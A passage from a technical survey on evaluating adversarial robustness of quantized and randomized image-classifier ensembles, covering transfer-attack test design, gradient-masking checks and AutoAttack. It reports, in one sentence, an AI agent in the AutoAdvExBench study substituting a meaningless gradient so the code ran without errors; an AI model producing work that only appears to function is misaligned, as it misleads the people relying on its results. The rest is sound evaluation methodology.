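distance ≈ (gap between the top logit and a rival) / (size of the gradient of that gap)

If the border is within reach, ARC adds a change large enough to fool that member, then rescales the total change to fit the limit. It discards the new change if keeping it would raise the expected accuracy.

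In the example, ARC starts with the first member and finds the change (0.1, −0.1), which fools it. For the second member, it finds (−0.1, 0.1), which fools the second, but the first then classifies the image correctly again. With either change, ARC correctly reports 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all members are linear and classify the image correctly, ARC fools at least one whenever an allowed change can. The proof doesn't cover the version for neural networks, which repeats the procedure in small steps and treats each member as linear near the current image.

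They tested it on pairs of full-precision networks trained with BAT, a defence that adversarially trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's adversarial examples. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Architecture | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
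| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

Under adaptive PGD, random choice seemed to add 9 to 15 points. Under ARC, every pair did worse than its first network alone.

Running PGD on the first network alone would already have exposed the error. The defence picked that network about 90% of the time, and for ResNet-20 this attack leaves it 45.7% accurate. Even if the second network were always right, the pair's accuracy would be about 0.9 × 45.7 + 10 = 51%, which is below the 61% reported under adaptive PGD.

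Ten random restarts did not make adaptive PGD stronger. Accuracy on the ResNet-20 pair was 63%, slightly higher than without restarts, even though extra restarts can only increase the expected loss that the attack finds.

They also chose at random among three networks trained with DVERGE, which makes adversarial examples transfer poorly between members. Each member was about 87% accurate on examples made for another. Adaptive PGD reduced the random ensemble's expected accuracy to 43%, and ARC reduced it to 15%. If even one of the three members classifies an image correctly, the expected accuracy on that image is at least a third. ARC must therefore have left all three members wrong on at least 55% of images, using a single change to each image, despite the low transfer between pairs of members.

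### Do the assumptions hold for quantized members?

ARC needs a list of members and their probabilities. Random precision provides one, but random rounding has far too many possible outcomes to list, so the attacker would have to run ARC on a sample of them.

ARC also needs gradients, which rounded activations block. The straight-through estimator can supply a gradient direction, but it may get the size wrong, and ARC uses both. ARC works on the logits, so saturated softmax outputs are not a problem. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales the gap between them and the gradient of that gap by the same factor, so the estimated distance stays the same.

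The analysis assumes that the random choice of precision doesn't depend on the image and stays hidden from the attacker. If the hardware runs faster at low precision, its timing might reveal which bit-width it used, and an attacker who queries the model could then sort the answers by precision.

Gradients may conflict less under random precision than in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests. The 8-bit and 12-bit versions of a network share their weights, whereas BAT and DVERGE train separate networks to resist each other's adversarial examples. PGD on the expected loss may therefore fail less often against random precision, but nobody seems to have tested this.

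### What randomness can add

In a later paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when a random choice between two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier wrong. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, but no single change fools both. Random choice beats the better classifier only if

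P > |η₁ − η₂|

In that case the best policy is to use each classifier half the time, which gives an expected error of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If the attacker can fool each classifier on 50% of images and P is 20%, the expected error falls from 50% to 40%. If the attacker can fool each classifier on every image, expected accuracy is at most 50%, and it reaches 50% only if no single change to an image fools both.

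The results for EMPIR suggest that P can be small for quantized networks. On nearly 99% of images, the later attack fooled at least two of EMPIR's three members. Picking one member at random instead of taking a vote would therefore give an expected accuracy of at most 34% on the same adversarial examples, even though they weren't designed to attack random selection.

Choosing the precision at random does not help against a transfer attacker whose examples are already fixed. The expected accuracy is then the average of the members' accuracies, which cannot be higher than the best member's. On BIM examples that Bernhard and colleagues made with a full-precision network, their 2-, 3- and 4-bit networks had 32%, 38% and 26% accuracy. A random choice among them would give 32% on average, less than always using the 3-bit network.

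Choosing the precision at random can help against an attacker who would otherwise match the target's precision. Direct BIM attacks reduced the accuracy of those three networks to 6%, 11% and 6%. With a random choice, examples made on any one of them would leave accuracy between 22% and 26%. That gain would shrink if the attacker optimized each example against all three networks together.

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, test such an attack on speech recognition systems that switch at random between three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. The attacker adds noise to a recording so that the system transcribes a chosen phrase. For one German model, noise made for the 32-bit format always produced the exact phrase in that format, but under random switching the transcript had at least one error 43% of the time. On average, only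 about 13% of the words were wrong, so the system still transcribed most of the attacker's phrase.

Pizarro and colleagues then averaged the attack's loss over all three formats, and every attack succeeded completely. For the German models of this type, the noise was only slightly louder than in the single-format attack, with a signal-to-noise ratio about 1 to 2 decibels lower. This is strong evidence against random switching between similar formats as a defense. It is weaker evidence about 4-bit image classifiers with a fixed perturbation limit, because a change that fools every precision may exceed that limit.

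No adaptive re-evaluation of *Double-Win Quant* with small perturbations appears to have been published by late 2026. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* reports only patch attacks on it, which succeeded 76% to 88% of the time on CIFAR-10. For the companion method to *Double-Win Quant*, the obvious test is to run ARC and a logit-based PGD over all 13 bit-widths, then score each example at every bit-width to get the exact expected accuracy. Each attack step would take roughly 13 times as much computation as a step against one network.

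## What would a fair transfer test look like?

The attack that broke EMPIR used the ensemble's weights. An attacker who has only a surrogate may do much worse, and a defence that stops this weaker attacker could still be useful. But the result of a transfer test depends heavily on which surrogates and attacks the evaluator chooses. In a common test, the evaluator makes the adversarial examples on the undefended network and applies them to the defended one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a defence can appear robust in this test merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the original network. Bernhard and colleagues used this design in their main test of their agreement filter.

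### What the attacker knows

An attacker without the weights may know anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything about the target. Each row of the table adds to what the attacker knows in the row before.

| The attacker knows | Surrogate | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | Public full-precision networks | Architecture, training data, precision |
| Architecture and training data | Full-precision networks trained to match | Whether and how the target is quantized |
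| Quantization method | Single networks at the target's bit-widths | How the target combines its members |
| The whole recipe | A home-made copy of the ensemble | Random seeds, and so the exact weights |

The evaluator has to train their own copy of the target with new random seeds. Reusing the target's seeds could reproduce its weights, which would make the experiment a white-box test.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who knows only the task and can download public models, but can't train a network or send the target many queries. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker know the training data but not the architecture or how the target prepares its input. Bernhard and colleagues' attacker fits neither description, because the surrogate was one of the ensemble's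 five members. The attacker therefore had that member's exact weights.

For a phone or a microcontroller, assuming that the attacker knows "only the task" is usually too generous to the defender. The attacker can buy the device and may be able to read the weights out of it. If the weights can be read, the right test is a white-box one. Sitawarin and colleagues give this warning about any model deployed to users, and cite a 2016 case study on Google's filter for phishing pages. Even if the memory is locked, the attacker can guess the likely bit-widths from the hardware, and may guess the original network too, because many products start from a well-known public one. Rounding a trained network involves little randomness, so an attacker who rounds the same network with the same software should get nearly the same result as the manufacturer. A manufacturer who trains the members from scratch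 at low precision keeps more secret, but an evaluator should still assume that the attacker can copy the whole training procedure.

A model on a server is easier to keep secret. There the attacker may know only the task, but can usually send queries.

### Choosing the surrogates

A test with a single surrogate can miss a serious weakness. Sitawarin and colleagues used 24 public models for CIFAR-10, grouped by how they were trained: ordinary training, adversarial training under an L∞ limit, adversarial training under an L2 limit, and training to withstand corruptions such as noise. Their defence, which trains a network on adversarial examples made from one model in each group, kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack. When they left the corruption group out of the defence's training, accuracy fell to 56.9%, and the strongest attack came from that group. An evaluator who had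 also left those surrogates out of the test would have reported higher accuracy.

A fair test includes both attacks made on a single surrogate and attacks made jointly on several, because joint attacks usually transfer better but can also do worse. In the benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, examples made with momentum on a ResNet-50 fooled nine other ImageNet networks and defences 28% of the time on average. Examples made jointly on the ResNet-50 and three other convolutional networks fooled the same nine, none of which served as a surrogate, 52% of the time. Against Sitawarin and colleagues' defence, however, the best of 33 joint attacks left 91.7% accuracy, 3 points more than the best single-surrogate attack left.

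Joint attacks gain more when the surrogates differ in architecture. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) covered the image regions that mattered most to a ResNet-18. This lowered accuracy by up to 30% for other convolutional networks, but by less than 10% for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their attack uses surrogates of both kinds, with gradients from the regions each surrogate relies on and from the rest of the image. Without momentum, it fooled transformers 47% of the time on average, compared with 20% for averaging the surrogates' outputs. Adding momentum to the averaging method raised its rate to 39%.

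A fair test includes low-bit surrogates even when the attacker doesn't know the target's precision. Yang and colleagues' 2-bit surrogates transferred better to other architectures than full-precision ones. Their full method, Quantization Aware Attack, simulates rounding inside the surrogate and adds a loss term that aligns gradients. In the same 2026 benchmark, it succeeded on 44% of images on average across 12 targets, compared with 33% for the momentum attack with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. None of these targets was quantized, so the benchmark doesn't show how large the advantage would be against a quantized ensemble.

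An evaluator could test such an ensemble by training surrogates at several bit-widths, with several seeds for each, and attacking them separately and together. The evaluator also needs to report how often each attack fools its own surrogate. If masked gradients keep an attack from fooling its surrogate, as probably happened with BIM on Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network, a low transfer rate doesn't show whether the target is robust.

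A second full-precision network, trained from a different seed, is a useful control target. If adversarial examples transfer to it as poorly as to the quantized network, quantization adds no protection.

### Methods that improve transfer

BIM follows the surrogate's gradient closely and so tends to exploit quirks that other networks don't share. Newer methods try to avoid this. The simplest is momentum, which the MIM attack uses. It accumulates a running direction g from all the gradients so far:

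gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁
xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The number μ sets how much of the old direction to keep. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, stops one large gradient from dominating. Directions that flip back and forth from step to step cancel, leaving those that recur to build up.

Input transformation averages the gradient over altered copies of the image, such as randomly resized and padded ones. An adversarial example that works on many versions of the image is less likely to depend on one network's exact response. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as an implicit ensemble, because each transformation followed by the surrogate acts like a slightly different network.

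Other attacks look for flat optima, which are regions where the surrogate's loss stays high all around the adversarial example. One of them, RAP, solves

maximize over allowed x′ of [ minimum over small n of L(x′ + n, y) ]

If the surrogate model's loss has a narrow peak, the target's peak may lie slightly to one side, and the example misses it. A broad plateau leaves more room for such differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, note that a point can have a flat neighbourhood with a sharp drop close by, so their attack penalizes both nearby falls in the loss and large nearby gradients.

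The table gives success rates, in percent, from the 2026 benchmark. All examples came from a ResNet-50 surrogate with ε = 16/255. The last column averages the 12 targets other than the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 37 | 8 | 22 |
| MIM (momentum) | 58 | 15 | 33 |
| DIM (momentum, random resizing) | 71 | 28 | 46 |
| RAP (flat optima) | 88 | 24 | 50 |
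| MEF (flat optima) | 95 | 68 | 76 |
| OPS (many transformations, random perturbations) | 99 | 91 | 90 |

The early tests of quantized ensembles relied on FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and SPSA. On these ImageNet targets, OPS succeeds about four times as often as BIM, so those tests may have greatly underestimated transfer. But its advantage may be smaller on other data. Sitawarin and colleagues were surprised to find plain PGD and PGD with momentum among the best of their 11 attacks on all three datasets. An attack on the surrogate's internal features was the strongest on CIFAR-10 and the weakest on the other two. An evaluator can't tell in advance which attack will work best, so they have to run several.

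### Keeping the comparison fair

Every attack should use the same ε and the same distance measure. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit and needs a confidence value κ instead. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial image-recognition services, set κ to 0 so that the attack would not have an option the others lacked, but acknowledges that attackers may prefer a large κ. Ravikumar and colleagues' results show that κ = 0 greatly weakens transfer. It is fairer to run PGD on Carlini and Wagner's logit difference with the common ε, and to continue for the full number of steps even after the surrogate misclassifies the example. This moves the example as far past the surrogate's decision boundary as the limit allows.

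Attacks should also get the same amount of computation. An attack that averages gradients over 20 transformed copies of an image needs 20 gradients per step, while BIM needs one, so Liu and colleagues fix the number of copies when they compare transformation methods. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* also recommends that researchers report how much computation their attacks use. Weak baselines are another problem in published comparisons. In that paper's tests, several newer gradient-based attacks do no better than VMI, an older gradient-based attack that their designers could have used as a baseline. Some papers on input transformation had compared their methods only with gradient-based attacks, which are weaker.

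Li and colleagues object that researchers usually test each improvement on its own, although an attacker can combine them. They tried many combinations at 8/255 on ten ImageNet networks, using each as the surrogate in turn. The strongest combination reduced average accuracy to 42.4%. It added random noise, deleted patches of the perturbation, resized and shifted the image, and used a form of momentum. Two more transformations made the attack slightly weaker, with accuracies of 43.1% and 44.1%. A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covers ten methods, whereas Li and colleagues cover more than 30.

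The target must process the examples as it would in use. Many networks resize and crop an image before classifying it, but researchers often skip this step. With BIM examples from a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues found that including it raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.2% to 87.8%. The 2026 benchmark recommends saving the examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since a real attacker can't submit pixel values between the 256 available levels. PNG is better than JPG for a quantized target, which may round its input again, because JPG compression changes the pixels and can push them past ε.

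### Scoring each image by its worst case

A network's accuracy under each of two attacks doesn't determine how many images it classifies correctly under both. Suppose each attack leaves the network 70% accurate on 100 images. If both attacks fool it on the same 30 images, the other 70 withstand both. If they fool it on entirely different images, only 40 withstand both. If the failures are independent, about 49 do.

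For k attacks that leave accuracies a₁ to aₖ, the share of images that survive all of them lies between

max( 0, 1 − Σ(1 − aⱼ) ) and the smallest aⱼ

If a network is 70% accurate under each of three attacks, the share of images it classifies correctly under all three can be anywhere from 10% to 70%. The range narrows if the network also makes mistakes without an attack. Suppose there are only two attacks, and the network misclassifies 10 of the 100 unaltered images and still gets those 10 wrong under both. Each attack then fools it on only 20 others, so it classifies at least 50 images correctly under both. The evaluator should include the unaltered image as one of the candidates, because an attack sometimes corrects a mistake.

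The worst-case score is therefore

worst-case accuracy = average over images of [ minimum over surrogates s and attacks a of (1 if the target is right on x′(s, a), otherwise 0) ]

A single successful adversarial example is enough to show that the target isn't robust on an image. Adding attacks can't raise a worst-case score, whereas a designer could improve an average by including weak attacks. Because the score depends on the attacks used, two defences are comparable only if they were tested with the same surrogates and attacks.

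Published scores usually come from more lenient tests. Sitawarin and colleagues ran 264 attacks, one for each pairing of 24 surrogates with 11 methods, and reported accuracy under the pairing that was most effective over the whole test set. Their 88.6% is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy. Li and colleagues average results over targets, then report the average across surrogates and the results for the best and worst surrogate. The score under the most effective pairing applies to an attacker who gets one try per image and cannot tell which example will work. It is worth reporting alongside the worst-case score, which applies to an attacker who can keep trying.

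If an ensemble chooses its precision at random, the evaluator should compute the expected accuracy on each candidate example before taking the minimum across candidates. Otherwise, a lucky draw would count as a successful attack. If the ensemble can reject images, the evaluator should report both the share answered wrongly and the share either answered wrongly or rejected, taking the worst case separately for each.

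### Defences built for this attacker

PubDef, Sitawarin and colleagues' defence, resembles adversarial training, except that the adversarial examples come from public models instead of the network being trained. On CIFAR-10, it needs only PGD examples from four source models. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, where "Transfer" is the accuracy under the strongest of the 264 attacks.

| Defence | No attack | Transfer |
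|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 |
| TRS ensemble | 90.7 | 30.1 |
| DVERGE ensemble | 88.6 | 33.4 |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9 | 66.7 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6 | 59.6 |
| One adversarially trained network | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 |

TRS and DVERGE reduce transfer between an ensemble's members, but in this comparison the adversarial examples came from outside the ensembles, and a single adversarially trained network resisted them better than either ensemble did. Low transfer between the members of a quantized ensemble is similarly weak evidence that the ensemble will resist examples made on an outside model. A fair test would include a single adversarially trained network as a baseline.

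PubDef offers no protection once the weights are known, as a white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, asked whether ordinary training settings can hinder both transfer and query attackers. They attacked ResNet-18s, and ensembles that average the logits of several ResNet-18s, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The transfer attack optimized each example jointly on ten surrogate models, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The table shows accuracy in percent for two learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights.

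| Target | Learning rate | No attack | Transfer | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| One network | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Seven networks, same data | 0.1 | 96 | 0 | 40 |
| Seven networks, same data | 0.0001 | 87 | 52 | 28 |
| Seven networks, separate data | 0.1 | 86 | 63 | 41 |
| Seven networks, separate data | 0.0001 | 65 | 61 | 20 |

With the usual learning rate of 0.1, an ensemble of seven networks trained on the same data was no more robust to transferred adversarial examples than a single network. Training each member on a separate part of the data raised accuracy under the transfer attack to 63% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points. For networks trained on the same data, a lower learning rate made the ensemble more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks.

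All ten surrogates used the default training settings, so the gain from a low learning rate may come from the mismatch between their settings and the target's. As Zimmer and Karame lowered the target's learning rate, its gradients became nearly perpendicular to those of a surrogate trained at 0.1. They did not test an attacker who guesses the low rate and trains surrogates to match. Their theoretical argument is also incomplete. They argue that a target whose loss curves more sharply has a lower upper bound on transfer, but in their formula sharper curvature by itself raises the bound. The bound falls only if the gradients of surrogate and target also become different enough to outweigh this effect.

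In a search for settings that balance robustness to both attacks, the best single network kept 87% accuracy without an attack, 51% under transfer attacks and 30% under query attacks. Adversarial training gave about 86%, 69% and 68%. Tuning the settings takes much less compute than adversarial training but protects less against both attacks.

### When transfer fails, the attacker can send queries

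An attacker whose transferred examples fail can often switch to querying the target, and the switch can matter a lot. Under the query-based Square Attack, PubDef's accuracy fell to 55.2% after 100 queries and 8.8% after 1,000, while the adversarially trained network still had 67.3%. *BlackboxBench* (2023) covers both transfer and query attacks, including query attacks that need class scores and ones that need only the label.

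Sitawarin and colleagues propose defending against query attacks separately, by limiting the number of queries, watching for suspicious patterns, returning only the label or adding noise. With a little random noise added to both networks, PubDef had 75.6% accuracy after 1,000 attack queries and 92.6% on unaltered images, compared with 76.5% and 85.2% for the adversarially trained network. An attacker who averages repeated answers would probably do better against both, since averaging has weakened other random defences.

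Query attacks on quantized targets need extra care because rounding can make them fail. ZOO, for instance, had almost no effect on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network. A fair test would include an attack that uses only labels and also let the attacker train a new surrogate on the target's outputs.

### Is transfer-only robustness worth claiming?

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that it makes sense to stop transfer attacks first, because attacking a public model and hoping that the examples transfer takes little skill or money. White-box attackers are rare in practice, they say, and defending against them lowers accuracy on ordinary images by more than most companies would accept. On ImageNet, their defence was about 63% accurate under the strongest transfer attack and 79% without one, compared with 36% and 63% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. The argument is strongest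 for tasks such as authentication or malware detection, where a single failed attempt can expose the attacker.

The main objection is that the protection depends on keeping information about the model secret, and such secrets seldom last. The weights may leak, a determined attacker can collect data and train a private surrogate, and new public models may resemble the target more closely than the old ones did. Sitawarin and colleagues list the first two as limitations of their own work. Extracting the weights from one device also exposes every other device that runs them, and replacing the model on devices already sold can be slow or impossible.

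A transfer-only claim is therefore reasonable for a model on a well-guarded server that allows few queries per user, if the claim names the surrogates and attacks used in the test. It is much weaker for quantized ensembles on small devices. Their low storage needs matter most on hardware that the attacker can buy and take apart, where the weights are hardest to keep secret.

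## What tests can rule out gradient masking in a quantized ensemble?

If an attacker can read the weights, the evaluator needs a white-box test. Masked gradients can make the attack in that test fail even when the network isn't robust. No test can rule out a better attack, but the evaluator can check for each known cause of such a failure.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in attack results that suggest masking:

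- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A transfer or query attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no perturbation limit fails on some images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points inside the limit, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger ε does not raise the success rate.

In each case, the attack has missed adversarial examples that it should have found. Gupta and Ajanthan also treat a lack of improvement from extra attack steps as a sign of masking. This sign is ambiguous, because an attack also stops improving once it has found all the adversarial examples it can. The lack of improvement is suspicious mainly when an undefended network keeps much of its accuracy under attack.

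Masking doesn't always produce all of these signs. On a binary ResNet-18, Gupta and Ajanthan found that extra steps did not help PGD and that examples made on a full-precision network worked better than those made on the binary one. But PGD succeeded more often as they raised ε, as it would on a network without masking, so varying ε alone would not have revealed the problem. They attribute the increase to PGD's random start. A larger ε lets the start land farther from the image, perhaps where the softmax is less saturated.

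A defence can also pass most of these tests and still be less robust than it appears. Gomes tested Feature Scatter, a defence for full-precision networks, on CIFAR-10. PGD beat the one-step attack, matched the query attack SPSA to within half a point, and reduced accuracy to 0% when the perturbation size was unlimited. Only the ε test gave a suspicious result. Doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 61.5%, while another defended network fell from 65% to 37%. A stronger set of attacks reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy at 8/255 to 39%.

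Masking can occur even when none of the five signs appears. Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network, had passed all five checks before Popovic and colleagues examined it. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255, adding noise to the weights of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised its accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the noise.

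If gradient-free attacks succeed no more often than gradient attacks, that is only weak evidence against gradient masking, because rounding can hinder both. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) relies on this evidence for a malware detector that rounds its inputs. Query attacks and other gradient-free attacks succeeded 19% to 32% of the time, no more often than gradient attacks, and the paper concludes that the robustness is real.

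### Why the transfer comparison is weak here

Comparing direct attacks with transferred examples is especially unreliable for quantized networks. Let D be the accuracy left by the direct attack, T the accuracy left by transferred examples and R the true robust accuracy. The comparison reveals masking only if

T < D

The direct attack can therefore overestimate robustness by as much as T − R without producing the warning sign. If adversarial examples transfer well, T is close to R, so the comparison can detect even a small overestimate. Between networks of different precision, T is often high even without gradient masking.

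In Bernhard and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, examples transferred from the full-precision network left the 2-bit network with 32% accuracy, and a direct BIM attack left it with 6%. Masking could have raised accuracy under BIM from 6% to 32% without being detected by a comparison of the two attacks. On the 1-bit network, transferred examples lowered accuracy by only 2 points more than BIM did, a gap that is easy to dismiss, but SPSA lowered it by 50 points more than BIM.

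An evaluator who has the weights can improve the comparison by using a smoother copy of the target as the surrogate, for example one with the same weights rounded more finely. Adversarial examples made on this copy should transfer better than those made on a separately trained network.

### A protocol

The order of the tests matters, because a fault in one member is easier to diagnose before the combination rule adds its own problems.

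| Step | Failure it catches | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack each member alone | Poor gradients in one member | A member with no defence keeps more than a few percent accuracy at 8/255 |
| 2. Try several backward passes for the rounding | Zero or misleading gradients | Accuracy changes a lot with the choice |
| 3. Rescale the logits | A saturated softmax | Accuracy drops clearly, although the member's decisions are the same |
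| 4. Use a loss that fits the combination rule | An attack on the wrong objective | Many examples raise the loss but don't change the ensemble's decision |
| 5. Raise the steps and restarts | An attack that stops too early | Accuracy is still falling at the largest budget |
| 6. Add gradient-free and boundary attacks | Masking that the earlier steps missed | They fool images that survived the gradient attack |
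| 7. Sweep ε | An attack that gets stuck | Accuracy falls slowly or levels off above zero |
| 8. Keep the worst case for each image | Attacks that fail on different images | The combined accuracy is well below that of the best single attack |

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned several such checks into automatic measurements in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They recommend testing the gradients on a small random sample of images before running the full attack.

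#### Members, gradients and logits

The full-precision member is a useful control in step 1 because it has no rounding to hinder the attack. If it has no defence but still keeps 10% accuracy at a generous limit, as EMPIR's did in the original evaluation, the attack is faulty. An adversarially trained member should keep some accuracy, so the evaluator has to compare it with a similar full-precision network.

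Each member of the ensemble needs its own test, even if several were trained the same way. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained full-precision networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training. They flagged a network as masked if its accuracy under 10-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With one group of settings, they flagged 7 of 10 runs that differed only in random seed.

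In the example reported in detail, the masked network looked more robust than a normal one under PGD (28.7% against 24.4%) but was only about half as robust under stronger attacks (10.4% against 20.3%). A designer using PGD to choose the best of several trained members would have picked the masked one.

For step 2, the evaluator keeps the real rounding on the forward pass and tries different slopes on the backward pass, such as 1 everywhere, 1 only within the quantizer's range, or the slope of a smooth curve that follows the staircase. The evaluator can also average the gradient over small random changes to the image, which Pintor and colleagues recommend when gradients are noisy. The best choice may differ between images, so it makes sense to keep the example with the highest loss on the real network for each image.

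A nonzero gradient may still be useless. Pintor and colleagues' first indicator flags images whose gradient is zero or impossible to compute, but the straight-through estimator usually gives a nonzero gradient, whether or not its direction is useful. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, describe an extreme case in which an AI agent replaced the gradient of a difficult component with that of the sum of the input pixels. The software ran without errors, but the gradient had nothing to do with the classifier. A quick check is to compare one FGSM step with random noise of the same size. If the step does no more damage than the noise, the gradient's direction is probably useless.

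Step 3 needs a separate scale for each member, because a 1-bit member may have far larger logits than the others. Large logits can also cause zero gradients without quantization. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a full-precision CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. Recording the share of zeros in the gradient at each scale shows whether saturation is causing them.

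#### A loss for the ensemble's decision

Tramèr and colleagues recommend a "consistent" loss, where a higher value always means a stronger attack. The average probability they used against EMPIR does not quite meet this standard, because it can still favor the correct class when the ensemble's vote is already wrong.

A consistent loss for a three-member majority vote is easy to build from the Carlini-Wagner penalty. The attacker picks a wrong class t and two members, a and b. For each of the two members, f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, so a negative f means that the member outputs t. The attack minimizes

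max(fₐ, −κ) + max(f_b, −κ)

with κ above zero. Neither term can be lower than −κ, so if the sum is below −κ, both terms must be negative. Both members then output t, and t wins the vote. There are three pairs of members and, on CIFAR-10, nine wrong classes, so a full search takes 27 runs per image. It ignores images on which all three members output different classes, where the result depends on how the ensemble breaks ties.

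Other decision rules need different losses. A weighted loss such as MORA's suits an ensemble that averages its members' outputs. If the ensemble can reject images, the attack must make enough members agree on one wrong class, and if it picks its precision at random, the loss should be averaged over the draws. Whatever the loss, the evaluator should count how many examples fool the stand-in used for the attack but not the real ensemble. Pintor and colleagues use this mismatch as an indicator that an attack isn't properly adapted to the defence.

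#### Steps, restarts and lost examples

Pintor and colleagues also measure whether an attack has converged. In their version, the attack lowers its loss, and L̂ₖ is the lowest loss it has found by step k. After n steps they compute

progress = (L̂ₙ₋₁₀ − L̂ₙ) / (highest L̂ − lowest L̂)

and flag the attack if the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement. Ten steps may be too few for a low-bit member, because its loss can stay flat while an activation approaches the next rounding border and then jump. A longer window would be safer.

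An attack can converge and still fall short of the highest achievable loss. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with momentum tended to do this whatever its fixed step size. The evaluator should therefore use several step sizes and restarts, and keep doubling the compute budget until a doubling lowers accuracy by at most a fraction of a percentage point.

An attack can also find an adversarial example and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular attack libraries returned the image from the last step, even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. One of the four was CleverHans, which Sen and colleagues used to test EMPIR. Majority votes like EMPIR's make this error more likely. Testers can avoid it by checking the complete ensemble after every step and saving the first image that fools it.

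#### Attacks without gradients

Step 6 should include at least one attack that uses class scores, such as Square Attack, and one that uses only the final label, such as the Boundary attack. The evaluator should compare their results with the gradient attack's on each image, because averages can hide gradient masking, as they did on Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary ResNet-18. If Square Attack succeeds on even a few images where PGD failed, PGD has missed adversarial examples.

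Gradient-free attacks must try input changes large enough to cross rounding thresholds. The Boundary attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so an adversarial example it finds counts only if the change is within ε.

#### Sweeping ε and combining the results

At ε = 0.5, an attacker can make every image the same grey, so with ten equally common classes no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10%. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace an image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero. An attack that leaves a higher accuracy at either value is broken. Smaller values of ε are also informative, because accuracy under an effective attack usually falls steeply as ε grows.

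The evaluator can reuse the adversarial examples found at each perturbation limit ε at every larger limit, so measured accuracy can't rise as ε grows. This reuse would hide an attack that gets weaker at larger ε, so it also helps to plot each attack's curve separately, without reused examples.

Step 8 calculates the worst-case score across all the attacks, including the transfer attacks. On Li and colleagues' masked network, four attacks left 19.2%, 18.9%, 19.2% and 12.2% accuracy separately, but 10.4% together. When the combined accuracy is this far below the accuracy under the strongest single attack, the attacks are failing on different images, and more attacks would probably lower it further.

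### AutoAttack and where it goes wrong

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, packages part of this protocol into four attacks with fixed settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images for each model. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail:

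- APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD with a loss based on logit ratios aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the border to each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step size of 2ε. In a 100-step run, its first three checks come after 22, 41 and 57 steps. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

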